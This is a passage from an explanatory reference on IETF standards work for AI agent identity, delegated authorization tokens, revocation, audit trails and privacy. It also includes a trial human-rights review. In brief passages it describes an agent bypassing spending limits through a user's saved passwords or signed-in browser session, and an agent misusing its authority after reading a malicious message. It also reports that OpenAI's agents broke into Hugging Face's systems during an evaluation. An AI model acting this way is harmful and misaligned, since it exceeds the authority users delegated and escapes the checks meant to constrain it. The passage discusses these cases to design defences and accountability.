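| Monitoring and remediation | Records actions and cuts access when risk changes | Audit logs MUST exist; notice of revocation is optional |

The draft also has two components alongside the layers, policy and compliance. It leaves both to each operator, so it contains no rule about, for example, how much money an agent may spend without asking.

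The credentials tie a public key to the agent's name, much as a DID document does. The document calls static API keys, the long passwords that many developers now give to agents, an "antipattern" because they don't identify their holder, rarely expire, and work for anyone who copies them.

Authentication has two main forms. The agent and the service can check each other's certificates while they set up an encrypted connection. This fails when a proxy or load balancer sits between them, because the connection ends there and the service never receives the agent's certificate. The agent can instead sign each request, and the signature stays with the request as it passes through the proxy. Someone could still copy a signed request and send it again, so services have to check that it is recent and was meant for them.

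### The booking as a chain of tokens

The traveller's wishes come in at the authorization layer. OAuth relies on an authorization server, which asks the user for approval and issues tokens. Suppose her travel account provides one that the hotel's booking service trusts. The booking could then go as follows.

1. The trip agent sends her browser to the authorization server. She signs in there, so the agent never sees her password, and approves up to $900 for flights and a hotel.
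2. The server sends the trip agent a one-time code. The agent redeems it, using its own credential to prove which program it is, and receives token A.
3. The trip agent asks the server to exchange token A for a narrower one. It receives token B, which only the hotel agent accepts and which covers one room for at most $400.
4. The hotel agent exchanges token B for token C, which only the hotel's booking service accepts.
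5. The booking service checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the limits on token C, and books the room.

Inside token C, the important fields might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "traveller-4821",
  "client_id": "spiffe://roomfinder.example/hotel-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://roomfinder.example/hotel-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://tripco.example/trip-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "https://bookings.hotel.example",
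  "scope": "rooms:book",
  "authorization_details": [{ "type": "room", "max_usd": 400 }],
  "exp": 1796121000
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the traveller, here by account number. The "client_id" field identifies the agent that received the token. The "act" field, which comes from RFC 8693, the IETF's 2020 standard for token exchange, identifies the party now acting for her, and the entry nested inside it identifies the party that acted before it. The "aud" field identifies the service that should accept the token, and "scope" gives the kind of action the token permits. A scope is only a label, so the dollar limit goes in a separate OAuth field for details. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:30 UTC on 1 December 2026.

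In a token exchange, the agent submits its old token and requests an audience and scope, and the server determines what to issue. Token C is narrower than token A because of the server's policy, but RFC 8693 does not require such a policy. The booking service never receives token B, so it would have accepted token C even if a badly configured server had written $900 into it.

If the hotel runs its own authorization server, as many will, the draft recommends an extra step. The hotel agent gets a signed grant from the traveller's server and exchanges it at the hotel's server for token C. The hotel's server must already trust the traveller's, which is plausible for two large companies with a contract but much less so for a small guesthouse.

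### A named human principal

When an agent acts for a person, the draft requires the service to consider both of them in deciding whether to allow a request, and requires audit logs to record the person. But an agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf or act for another program, such as a scheduled job. Neither rule applies in those cases, and no other rule requires a human or a company to answer for the agent. This is harmless for a nightly backup, but for an agent that buys things or e-mails strangers, a safety researcher would probably want at least an accountable organisation on record.

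*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) gives the most detailed list of what is missing. Reece, a consultant, addressed this individual draft to WIMSE in August. It sets out ten requirements for a future solution but does not propose one. It defines the principal as the human "or other ultimately-accountable entity", so a company could also qualify.

Reece would require that any service be able to check that no agent along the chain has changed the principal. Token exchange does not guarantee this between organisations. The booking service reads "traveller-4821" in token C because the authorization server put it there, and it cannot independently confirm that token A named the same person. If everyone relies on a single server, this gap is small, because that server handled every exchange. In a chain of three or four servers, each must rely on what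 the previous one reported.

A second requirement is that a service check both the agent's permissions and those of the person it acts for. Suppose the hotel agent has permission to cancel bookings, and someone sends it a message containing another guest's booking number. If the hotel checks only the agent's permission, it will cancel the other guest's booking. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The hotel could avoid it by giving the agent exactly the traveller's permissions, but anyone who hijacked the agent could then do everything she can. Reece would allow the cancellation only if the agent has permission to cancel and the booking belongs to the traveller. Kasselman and colleagues come close to this rule when they tell services to consider both identities, but they do not state it.

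Naming a person does not show that she approved the particular action. Under the July draft, an authorization server that determines a request needs explicit confirmation SHOULD refuse it or ask her, for example through a notification on her phone. A click on "yes" in the agent's own window MUST NOT be enough by itself, because the server has to record the approval. This rule is valuable because the company that makes the agent also controls what its window displays. But each server decides which requests need confirmation. The draft also acknowledges that the existing protocol for such notifications fits badly when approval is needed halfway through a task.

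Reece goes considerably further, proposing that the delegated authority itself mark which actions need a person's approval. Agents down the chain could add marks but never remove them. Each approval would cover one exact action, including its amount and target, and would work only once. If the traveller approved a room for $380, the agent could not use the approval for a $390 room or for a second room at $380. A service that could not interpret a mark would have to refuse the action. Reece admits that evidence of an approval shows what the system committed to displaying to the traveller, not whether she understood it.

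Naming the traveller to every service also makes her easier to track. Under the July draft, tokens SHOULD contain little personal information, and operators MUST keep her identity from unrelated services. The draft does not require a different account number for each service, although OpenID Connect already supports this, so the airline and the hotel could both receive "traveller-4821" and match their records. A privacy advocate could reasonably ask for a rule requiring separate numbers. This would not hinder safety investigations, because the authorization server could still connect the two numbers after an accident.

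### Limits on passing authority on

The July draft recommends attenuation but does not require it. Agents SHOULD request the least access they need, and services SHOULD use narrower tokens when they pass a request on. The draft describes tools forwarding the tokens they receive as another "anti-pattern". It sets no limit on the number of agents in a chain. Andreasen's request for more on chains had little visible effect by July, since the text still treats an agent called by another agent much like any other online service.

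For calls inside a single company, the draft recommends a stronger token, called a transaction token. The hotel may run separate programs for rooms, payments and e-mail. If they all pass token C to one another, a thief who finds it in a log file can book a different room. With a transaction token, the server signs the $380 price as part of the token, so the thief cannot change the amount or start a new purchase.

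Reece would require attenuation and let any service verify it from what the agent presents. One way is to send the whole chain of permissions. The traveller's server signs a statement that the trip agent may spend $900, the trip agent signs one letting the hotel agent spend $400, and the booking service checks that each amount is no larger than the last. Among the proposed mechanisms, *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) narrows authority through ordinary token exchange. Rafael Asor announced a draft on "verifiable attenuated delegation" in September, according to the IETF (2026) index of the WIMSE mailing list.

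Sending the whole chain discloses private information, a problem these proposals will have to deal with. The hotel would learn that the traveller had set aside $900 for the trip, which could help it decide what price to offer her. It might also learn the name of every company whose agent had handled the request. In token exchange, the hotel relies on a statement from the server, which reveals less but which the hotel cannot check.

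Attenuation also has a loophole, because it limits each token only relative to its parent. Suppose the trip agent, which holds $900 of authority, asks three hotel agents to find a room and gives each of them $400 of that authority. Each token obeys the rule, but together they allow $1,200 of spending. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total, so the agents or services must contact a common server before they spend. The traveller's bank is the most obvious place to keep the total for money, but there may be no equivalent for other kinds of authority, such as the number of e-mails an agent may send in her name.

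Even perfect attenuation covers only authority that the traveller delegates through tokens. Reece points out that the requirements cannot help if the agent can also use her saved passwords or a browser session in which she is already signed in. The agent can then go around the $400 limit. Many agents still sign in as the customer, so this is probably the largest practical gap, and no token standard can close it. Operators would have to keep those credentials away from agents, and websites would have to refuse agents that try to sign in with them. The requirements also would not stop an agent from misusing authority that it properly holds, for example after reading a malicious message.

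### Revocation and the thirty-minute problem

Kasselman and colleagues rely mainly on expiry to withdraw authority. They describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, but do not say how short the lifetime should be. Services MAY also subscribe to security notices through the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework. A service that receives a notice of revocation MUST stop accepting the token "without undue delay". A hotel that never subscribes can keep accepting a revoked token until it expires without breaking any rule.

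In a delegation chain, one token's expiry does not necessarily limit the next token's. RFC 8693 treats an exchange as a one-time event. The server may consider the old token's expiry when setting the new one's, but it does not have to, and whether revoking the old token affects the new one depends on the implementation. The July draft adds no rule on either point.

Suppose each of the three tokens lasts ten minutes, and the server checks only whether the token it receives is genuine and unexpired. The traveller gives her approval at 10:00 and changes her mind a few seconds later. In the worst case, each agent exchanges its token just before the token expires.

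| Token | Issued | Expiry with a fresh ten minutes each time | Expiry capped at the parent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, for the trip agent | 10:00 | 10:10 | 10:10 |
| B, for calling the hotel agent | Just before 10:10 | Just before 10:20 | 10:10 |
| C, for calling the booking service | Just before 10:20, or before 10:10 if capped | Just before 10:30 | 10:10 |

Without a cap, the hotel agent can still book a room almost thirty minutes after the traveller withdrew her consent, although no token lasted more than ten. In general, a chain of *n* tokens that each last *L* minutes can stay valid for up to *n* × *L* minutes after the user withdraws consent. With the cap, the limit is *L*, however long the chain. The whole chain would then have expired within six minutes if she had withdrawn her consent at 10:04.

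The server could also look up her consent at every exchange. It would then have refused to issue token B, and the worst case would be a withdrawal just after it issued token C, which would leave ten minutes of access. The server has to check her original approval, because checking only whether token B was revoked would miss a withdrawal that affected token A. A lookup also becomes difficult once the hotel has its own authorization server, which may never be notified that she withdrew consent. The cap is easier to apply across companies because the expiry time is in the token or grant that the hotel's server receives.

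Capping makes long tasks less convenient. If the hotel agent makes its exchange at 10:09, it gets a token that lasts one minute. An agent that works through the night would have to return to the traveller's server every ten minutes for a new token A and rebuild the chain. The server can issue the token without waking her, and it can check at each renewal whether she has withdrawn permission. Some operators will still find the renewals a nuisance, and they could choose a longer-lasting first token to avoid them.

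Reece proposes a different limit and does not mention a cap. Each service would keep its own copy of the list of revoked credentials and refuse requests when the copy was older than a set age. With a limit of two minutes, a revocation would take effect about two minutes after it reached the published list. Reece prefers this to asking the issuer about every request, because the issuer would be slow, might be offline, and would learn where the traveller's agent was shopping. The last of these is the "phoning home" objection from the debate over digital licences, and Reece acknowledges that avoiding it makes fast revocation harder.

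Kasselman and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite in some cases, also on privacy grounds. Where a token would reveal too much, they suggest that the agent should carry a meaningless string and the service should query the issuer for its meaning. The hotel then learns less about the traveller, and revocation can take effect almost at once, but the issuer learns of every use. Which design is more private depends on whether the traveller has more reason to distrust the hotel or the issuer, and a standard could usefully specify when each is appropriate.

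None of these measures cancels a room that the agent has already booked. Approval beforehand matters more than revocation for actions that are hard to undo.

The WIMSE document could state in one sentence that a token obtained by exchange MUST NOT expire later than the token handed in. This rule needs no new protocol, and the authorization server already has the information to apply it. Anyone could propose it on the WIMSE list, and a safety researcher could include the arithmetic above. Operators with long-running agents might object, and the group might settle for SHOULD NOT, but even that would go further than the July text.

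### The new OAuth charter

The OAuth working group changed its charter while WIMSE was considering the draft. On 7 May its chairs, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef and Hannes Tschofenig, announced a proposal they had written with Deb Cooley, the responsible area director. The first version of its item on agents committed the group to new mechanisms for "identity and authorization chaining" where agents act across several organisations. The final version commits the group to mechanisms for "authorization of automated agents working on behalf of users", including across organisations.

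The older wording mainly covered passing authority from one program to another, while the new wording also covers how a person first authorises a single agent. Mohamad Khalil Yossif, who runs the company Yuthent, welcomed the change and called this first authorisation the harder problem.

The record does not support crediting the change to public comment, or to Yossif's in particular. On 10 May he asked whether the group's scope included proof that a specific person approved a specific action. Rifaat Shekh-Yusef (2026) replied that the chairs were already "in the process of updating" the item and pasted in the new text. The thread does not show who had asked for the update. Another participant had asked on 7 May whether the group would continue its work on chaining, and Shekh-Yusef answered that nothing ruled it out.

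The formal consultation came later and did not change the charter's sentence on agents. The steering group, the IESG, invited comments from 21 to 31 May. Mohamed Boucadair, a member of the steering group, had asked on 19 May whether the OAuth group would explain how to apply existing OAuth standards to agents. He wrote on 29 May that his comments had been addressed, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), but the sentence he had quoted is unchanged in the approved charter.

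At least one outsider, Knowles (2026), missed the deadline by five days. *Comment on OAuth WG Recharter* proposed adding "exhaustible authority", which presumably means authority that runs out as an agent uses it and would be relevant to the $1,200 problem.

As far as the public record shows, the wording on agents was settled in the two weeks before anyone outside the group was formally invited to comment. Anyone who wanted different wording had to be reading the OAuth list in early May or know one of the three people drafting the text. Yossif did get a reply from Shekh-Yusef, who told him that his problem seemed to be in scope even under the old charter, although his document was not yet a specification.

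The charter allows the OAuth group to work on agents but sets no deadline for that work. The closest of its three milestones is the transaction token specification, due to go to the steering group in December 2026. According to the IETF (2026) minutes, George Fletcher told the group's 1 June meeting that he had used Claude to find 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months. He said this was too many for one person to read and asked how the group should choose among them. New drafts were still arriving in November, including one on "agent passports". A researcher with a few days to spare would probably achieve more by proposing changes to the draft that WIMSE has adopted than by writing a new one.

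## Tracing an agent's actions back to a person

The tokens in the booking show who delegated what to whom, but they expire within minutes, and each company logs them in its own way. If the traveller ends up with a $700 suite, several companies hold parts of the explanation and nobody can easily combine them. In May 2026 Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, proposed that the IETF standardise these records. They called the effort AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). There are good reasons for safety researchers to want it and for privacy advocates to worry about it.

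### What an audit record contains

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. She wants a refund but cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

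Under their proposal, each party records its own part of the work. The table applies their four types of record to the hotel booking.

| Record | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, model responses, approvals and refusals | The traveller asks for a flight and a hotel for at most $900 |
| Delegation | One party passing authority to another | The trip agent lets the hotel agent book a room for at most $400 |
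| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | A token exchange cuts the limit from $900 to $400 |
| Action | A call that took effect at a tool or service | The booking service reserves a suite for $700 |

The hotel's action record might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-03",
  "trace_id": "trip-7f2",
  "parent_id": "del-02",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:04:00Z",
  "type": "action",
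  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "hotel-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "traveller-4821" },
  "action": { "operation": "book_room", "usd": 700 },
  "delegation_chain": ["traveller-4821", "trip-agent", "hotel-agent"],
  "authorization": { "scope": ["rooms:book"], "max_usd": 400 }
}
```

Kühlewind and Birkholz's own examples have no fields for money, and all their field names are provisional. The two most important fields are "trace_id", which is the same in every record of the trip, and "parent_id", which identifies the event that led to the recorded one.

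The hotel can record these two values only if they arrive with the request. The agent could send them inside its access token, in an extra "audit" field, or in HTTP headers such as Audit-Trace-ID and Audit-Parent-ID. Many companies already use a similar W3C standard, Trace Context, to follow requests through their own systems, but it would need to be extended to cover identity, delegation and permissions.

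An investigator could then rebuild the chain as follows.

1. Take the trace_id from the hotel's record of the suite.
2. Ask each company's store for every record with the same trace_id.
3. Follow the parent_ids back from the booking to the delegation, and from there to the traveller's instruction.
4. Replay the authorization transitions in order to find what each agent was allowed to do at 10:04.
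5. Compare that with what happened.

If the hotel agent's limit was $400, the hotel accepted a booking it should have refused. If the trip agent passed on the full $900, its maker is more likely to be at fault. If the traveller approved the suite on her phone, she probably has to pay.

### Whether the records can be trusted

A company whose agent made an expensive mistake has a motive to edit its log. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat the agent as untrusted and want a separate service to keep its records. A hotel that receives a request from the agent, for example, writes its own record from that request, so the record does not depend on the agent's account. For important actions, the parties can also register a fingerprint of each record in a transparency log, a list that anyone with access can check and nobody can change undetected. If a company later alters a record, the record will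 no longer match its fingerprint.

Vendors already sell some of the tools needed to trace an agent's actions. Traefik Labs announced a product that sends fingerprints of a customer's gateway logs to a transparency log while the contents stay with the customer, according to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026). Outside witnesses can check that nobody has shortened the history. In August the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, a specification that uses a computer's hardware to prove which software an agent ran and under which policies. AMD, Intel and Microsoft support it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*.

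Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. They also do not try to ensure that the model behind an agent is aligned with its user's wishes. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie or an API key instead of OAuth. This is common because many agents sign in as the customer. If an agent booked a hotel suite this way, the hotel would record the traveller as the person who booked it.

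### A declined request and a session in November

Birkholz and Kühlewind circulated a draft charter on Wednesday 20 May and asked for comments by that Friday. According to Birkholz (2026), Thomas Fossati had warned of "quite a lot of overlap" with four existing groups. When Brooks (2026) asked how the parties would assert their identities, Kühlewind replied that the group would rely on identifiers from other groups and added a sentence to the charter saying so.

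On the Friday, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, formally requested a session aimed at forming a working group. Pamela Dingle of Microsoft joined the two authors as a proponent. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, less than three weeks before the Vienna meeting. The request's document history gives no reason. Overlap is a plausible reason, but this is a guess based on the IETF leadership also holding back new work in WIMSE.

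The session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF agenda ruled out presenting solution drafts and gave three speakers five minutes each for use cases. Jonathan Rosenberg covered end users, Warren Kumari covered companies setting up cloud services, and Nick Steele covered audio and text conversations. The chairs reserved ten minutes near the end for questions to gauge support for a working group. By the start of December, the IETF had apparently not published minutes or a decision.

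Privacy had little space in the plan. On the agenda, it shared a heading with scope in Kühlewind's ten-minute overview. In the May charter, it appeared only in the last of four deliverables, a guide to good practice that would cover "privacy-aware auditing". Under the charter, the group would not define auditing policies, so questions such as who may open the records and how long companies keep them would fall to operators and lawmakers.

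### Accountability and Flanagan's objection

Before anyone can be held responsible for harm caused by an AI agent, someone has to answer the question "Which AI Did It?" (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026, *How to Count AIs*). Agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often several copies built on different models. Without durable records made at the time, an investigator may have nothing to work from.

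Existing law covers some of the damage. The payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate 2026 conference that people's protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations, according to Biometric Update. The traveller might get her $700 back that way without anyone tracing the purchase back to a person. Card rules do not help someone whose medical records an agent has sent to a stranger, and who may not discover the leak for months.

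Accountability does not always require a person's name. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. No customer had asked the agents to book or buy anything, so investigators needed to identify the company running them. A customer's identity matters when the dispute is about what she asked for, or when she is misusing the agent.

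Flanagan, a consultant on digital identity, accepts that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. But she points out that services have other reasons that require much less information. A website that wants to offer agents a more efficient interface needs to know only that its visitor is an agent. She objects that records built for liability could reveal private information about people to others. Someone may use an agent because of a disability, to look for affordable housing, or to work out whether they can afford to retire. Records of the agent's work can reveal that person's purpose, their constraints and the decisions they are willing to leave to software. If services can match those records, they can learn more about the person than any of them needed to know.

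An interaction record contains this kind of information by design. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge the problem and add that a company receiving the audit context learns roughly how large the task is, who took part earlier, and how the steps fit together. They call these concerns more than theoretical, because people already use similar tracing data to profile accounts and plan attacks. Even a log that holds only fingerprints reveals when an interaction took place.

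### Pairwise pseudonyms

One remedy is to give each service a different pseudonym for the traveller and have her own provider keep the list that connects them. This works only if every other shared identifier also differs between services. If both companies receive the trace_id "trip-7f2", they can match her records without knowing her name. They could also match them by the agent's signing key or the delegation chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that separate identifiers for each service "could" replace the common one, and suggest replacing the delegation chain with a meaningless string when a request leaves a company. A privacy advocate could ask for both to be the default.

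Investigators would no longer be able to match records themselves. They would depend on a provider that might have closed, or that might have caused the accident and want to get rid of the list. The provider could register a fingerprint of the list in a transparency log beforehand, which would expose any later changes but would not force the provider to hand over the list.

Pseudonyms would also protect the traveller less than they seem to, because an airline needs a passenger's name and the hotel will probably ask for it at the desk. They help mainly before she buys, when her agent asks twelve hotels for prices and eleven of them have no reason to know who she is.

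### Sealed records

Another option is to keep the full record but encrypt it so that only an auditor can read it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest this for chain identifiers and the results of tool calls. The hotel would store the encrypted record and register its fingerprint. If the traveller disputed the bill, the auditor would decrypt the record and check it against the fingerprint.

The weakness is that the auditor could read everything at any time. Splitting the key among several holders reduces this risk. Suppose the key is the number 7 and three organisations share it so that any two can recover it.

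1. Someone picks a straight line that has the value 7 at zero, such as y = 7 + 5x.
2. The three holders receive the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22.
3. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off 7 at zero.
4. One holder alone has a single point, and a line can pass through that point and any other value at zero.

Real systems use much larger numbers and work with remainders, so a single share reveals nothing. A consumer agency, a court and a digital-rights group could each hold a share.

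A deeper problem with sealing is that a long-lived key can open years of stored records, much like the static RSA keys that the IETF removed in TLS 1.3. Anyone who steals the shares, or a government that compels two holders to cooperate, can read the whole archive. The holders could use a new key every month and destroy each one after a year. A thief would then get at most about a year of records, but nobody could use the destroyed keys' records to investigate a harm discovered later. Opening records also takes time, so sealing suits disputes better than emergencies in which someone has to find and stop an agent within minutes.

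Sealing with split keys is probably the best available compromise for actions that could seriously hurt someone, but it would be excessive for a search of hotel prices. The IETF could specify the encryption and key expiry, but it cannot appoint the key holders the scheme depends on.

### Proof of authority without a name

Flanagan also notes that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The zero-knowledge proofs proposed for digital licences could show that a customer of a recognised provider had approved the $400 booking, without revealing anything else.

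The drawback is that nobody can trace the action afterwards. If the agent books the room and causes damage, the hotel has nobody to pursue and no way to warn the customer that her agent is misbehaving. Someone the hotel had banned could also return under a new proof. A deposit can replace a name when the worst likely loss is a few hundred dollars, but no practical deposit would cover the losses from an agent that defrauds people by e-mail. The provider could instead guarantee its customers' behaviour and pay for the damage. It would then want to know which customer was responsible, so it would keep its own records, and the privacy problem would move from the hotel to the provider.

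### Bots that sign their requests

Websites face a simpler form of this problem whenever a program visits them. Programs normally identify themselves with a line of text that anyone can fake, so websites often resort to blocking network addresses. Web Bot Auth replaces the line of text with a signature, and Kühlewind's request listed the IETF group working on it (webbotauth) among the overlapping efforts.

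1. A bot's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one on its own web domain.
2. The bot signs each request and says where to find the key.
3. The website fetches the key and checks the signature.

The website learns which operator is responsible for the bot but nothing about the operator's customers. For a large agent company with millions of users, this provides accountability with little loss of privacy. If the traveller instead runs her own agent from her own domain, she is the operator, and her signature identifies her at every site the agent visits.

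The main objection is that signing could become compulsory in practice. Websites might admit only signed bots whose operators are on an approved list. Small search engines, academic researchers, archivists and people who want to stay anonymous would be the first to lose access. A few companies handle traffic and security for a large share of websites, so one company's list could shut a newcomer out of much of the Web. Cloudflare, whose engineers helped write the design, is one of these companies.

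The reply is that signing is optional and anyone with a domain can publish a key without permission. The protocol identifies the sender and leaves each website to decide whom to admit. Websites already block unknown bots crudely, by network address, which tends to hurt small operators and users of anonymity services most. A signature would at least let a small operator earn a reputation that it keeps when its network address changes.

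The reply is right about the specification, but the objection is about what websites will do with it, and the history of Aadhaar in India is a reason to take the objection seriously. The IETF cannot oblige a website to admit anyone, but its 2024 Privacy Pass standard offers an alternative. It defines tokens that show a visitor has passed some check without revealing which visitor it is. A website could accept either a signature or a token, which would protect anonymous visitors if they could find an issuer willing to give them tokens.

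## The human rights research group and a trial review of an agent draft

Pseudonyms, audit logs and rules about which bots a website admits affect people's rights, including the right to speak anonymously. The Human Rights Protocol Considerations group (HRPC) has studied how protocols affect such rights since December 2015. It is part of the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research arm, and has published a list of questions that anyone can ask about a draft. HRPC cannot make a working group answer the questions, and there is little evidence on whether they have changed any protocol.

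### How the group began

Civil-society researchers started the group. In late 2014, at the IETF's 91st meeting in Hawaii, participants in its security work debated a proposal for research on protocols and human rights. *Human Rights at the IETF* (Varon and ten Oever, 2015) explains that the proposal went beyond the IETF's earlier guidance on privacy, because it suggested that protocols could also strengthen or threaten freedom of expression and association. The IETF draft *draft-doria-hrpc-proposal* stated its goal as an informational RFC and directed discussion to a mailing list hosted by Article 19, a free-expression organisation named after the relevant article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

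According to the timeline in IRTF's *HRPC @ IETF 126 Vienna*, the organisers screened a film, *Net of Rights*, at an IETF meeting a month before the IRTF chartered the group. The group's former chairs include Avri Doria and Niels ten Oever. The early contributors came almost entirely from outside industry. In *Human Rights Protocol Considerations Methodology*, Varon, ten Oever and colleagues (2016) listed their affiliations as Coding Rights, Article 19, a human rights research centre and two universities. By contrast, all six people who wrote the agent draft that the WIMSE group has adopted work for companies.

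### Why a research group cannot bind a working group

A separate steering group approves the IRTF's documents, which are not candidates for any level of Internet Standard. HRPC's guidelines therefore represent only the research group's consensus, whereas RFC 7258, the policy on pervasive monitoring, went through the whole IETF. Someone who asks the WIMSE group about surveillance can cite RFC 7258 as IETF policy and expect an answer, but the group can ignore her if she cites only HRPC's guidelines.

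She can still take part in WIMSE as an individual and raise the same problem there as a technical objection. The guidelines may help her find the problem, but her leverage comes from the consensus rule, which requires the group to answer such objections.

A research group probably gains one advantage from being outside the standards process. It does not need the agreement of the companies whose protocols it criticises, so it can publish things that a working group made up mostly of vendors might never accept.

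### The questions in RFC 8280 and RFC 9620

The group's first major document was RFC 8280, *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations*, in October 2017. It contained a shared vocabulary for connecting protocols' technical properties with rights, and a first set of guidelines. In an early research draft on the same subject, ten Oever had argued that the characteristics of the Internet that support rights might degrade if nobody defined and protected them, because they compete with other values.

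The revised guidelines are RFC 9620, *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024). They have 21 headings, most with an explanation, an example and a list of the rights affected. Their questions for protocol designers include the following, in shortened form.

- Intermediaries: does the protocol depend on or allow special functions at machines between the two ends?
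- Open standards: does it require another standard that is behind a paywall?
- Anonymity and pseudonymity: are its identifiers persistent, used in several contexts or tied to real-world identities, and can users reset them?
- Censorship resistance: does it create choke points, and does it make clear when and why someone has restricted access?
- Remedy: can it help someone who has been harmed to get redress without disproportionately affecting other people's rights, especially privacy?

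W3C's council decided the same paywall question in 2026, when it allowed a digital credentials specification to depend on an ISO standard.

Some of the examples show how a small design choice can affect millions of people. Engineers developing IPv6, the current version of the Internet's addressing system, discussed putting a device's fixed hardware number into its Internet address, which would have let anyone observing the traffic recognise the device in different places. Later work on temporary addresses was meant to prevent this. In another example, a website that has to block a page for legal reasons can return the status code 451 to let the reader know why.

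Grover and ten Oever describe five ways to review a draft. A reviewer can go through the list of questions, read the draft closely and speculate about its effects, interview its authors and other experts, interview people it affects, or study software that already uses it. Interviewing authors may be especially useful to an outsider because it can help the finished review have an effect. Studying real software gives better evidence but usually comes too late to change much. Grover and ten Oever warn that a review at the final round of comments is unlikely to lead to significant changes. Roughly the same thing happened to the banks that wrote to the TLS group when it was on its fifteenth draft.

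### Colin Perkins's advice and other doubts

In November 2021 Colin Perkins, then the IRTF's chair, gave the group a detailed review of version 10 of the guidelines. He thought they were important and could be useful to the IETF, but advised the group to present them as part of designing a protocol instead of as a "human rights review", which engineers might find antagonistic. He also had several other requests:

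- more explanation of what each right means in practice, since free speech, for example, has different legal limits in the United States and Europe
- a neutral account of trade-offs, such as the conflict between treating all traffic equally and giving priority to emergency calls
- clearer advice on what a designer should actually do

Ten Oever replied that the aim was a usable document, and that it could not examine the regulations of 194 countries.

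The published version partly followed Perkins's advice. It encourages designers to consider human rights during the design process, though it does so in a section titled "Conducting Human Rights Reviews". It changed less on trade-offs and practical advice. Grover and ten Oever decline to recommend specific practices because IETF protocols are too varied. This is reasonable for a list meant to cover both e-mail and network routing, but an engineer who works through it may find many problems and have little idea which to fix first.

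Grover and ten Oever concede that nobody can deduce a protocol's effect on rights from its design alone, and that a full assessment also needs to cover how people build and use the protocol. This applies to agents too. An authorization server can put a $400 limit in a token, but the limit is useless if the hotel's software does not check it.

Engineers may also object that the whole exercise is political. The French network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2024), in *RFC 9620 : Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, describes the RFC as explicitly political and recommends it to anyone who designs network protocols, because protocols have concrete consequences for their users. Someone who wants the IETF to stick to engineering could still decide not to read it because it is political.

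### What the reviews achieved

Any participant can carry out a human rights review, and the group keeps a public repository of its volunteers' reviews. Grover and ten Oever cite the repository as it stood in December 2020 and write that researchers and practitioners inside and outside the group have tested the guidelines, but they do not name any draft that changed because of a review. They also call the method a work in progress and note that it can be hard to attribute specific effects on people to a protocol.

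It would be easier to measure the reviews' effect on the drafts themselves. The IETF keeps old versions of its drafts, so someone could compare the text before and after each review and ask the authors why they changed it. This would take perhaps a few weeks. The results would help an AI safety researcher decide whether to review agent drafts the same way, because the case for doing so now depends mostly on how reasonable the questions are.

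### The group's agendas and agents

The group's agendas for the four IETF meetings from July 2025 to July 2026 list eleven talks, none about agent protocols. *Agenda IETF123* (IRTF, 2025) lists the Madrid talks, which were on "rewilding" the Internet, Internet shutdowns in Iran, and the law on technology in armed conflict. The agenda for Montreal in November 2025 listed talks on China's control of its Internet and on the export of its censorship technology (IRTF, 2025). The agenda for Shenzhen in March 2026 listed talks on child safety, on how organisations fail people harmed online, and on whether security really conflicts with interoperability (IRTF, 2026).

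The agent draft had been public for more than four months by the Vienna meeting in July 2026. IRTF's *Agenda IETF126* (2026) lists talks on measuring networks, the influence of large cloud companies, and bringing human rights into standards development. Three days later, more than 200 people in Vienna voted on whether to start a working group on agent protocols.

Agendas do not record e-mails or remarks from the floor, so members may have discussed agents informally. The group was also due to meet in San Francisco on 16 November. *IRTF at IETF-127 in San Francisco* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the time of that session but not its talks. The session overlapped with one on the decentralisation of the Internet, which many of the same people might want to attend, and a proposed research group on networking for AI was scheduled to meet half an hour after it ended.

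The lack of talks on agents does not mean that the group has the wrong priorities. A national Internet shutdown is a more immediate threat to people's rights than a badly scoped token. The group also has little capacity. Its July slides listed only Mallory Knodel as a current chair and put "active" in quotation marks when describing its two drafts. In 2021, one of these, on freedom of association, was waiting for a volunteer to shepherd it towards publication, and five years later it still needed revision. In Vienna, three twenty-minute talks filled the hour. Anyone who wants the group to consider agents will probably have to do the work and offer to present it.

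### A trial review of the agent draft

The trial review below is this reference's own work and has no standing with HRPC or the IETF. It applies five of the RFC 9620 questions to the 6 July version of the agent draft by Kasselman and colleagues. WIMSE has since replaced that version with its own, so later text may resolve some of these points.

| Question, shortened | What the July draft provides | Result |
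|---|---|---|
| Can the protocol work without a single point of control? | Each organisation can run its own authorization server, if the servers already trust one another | Answered |
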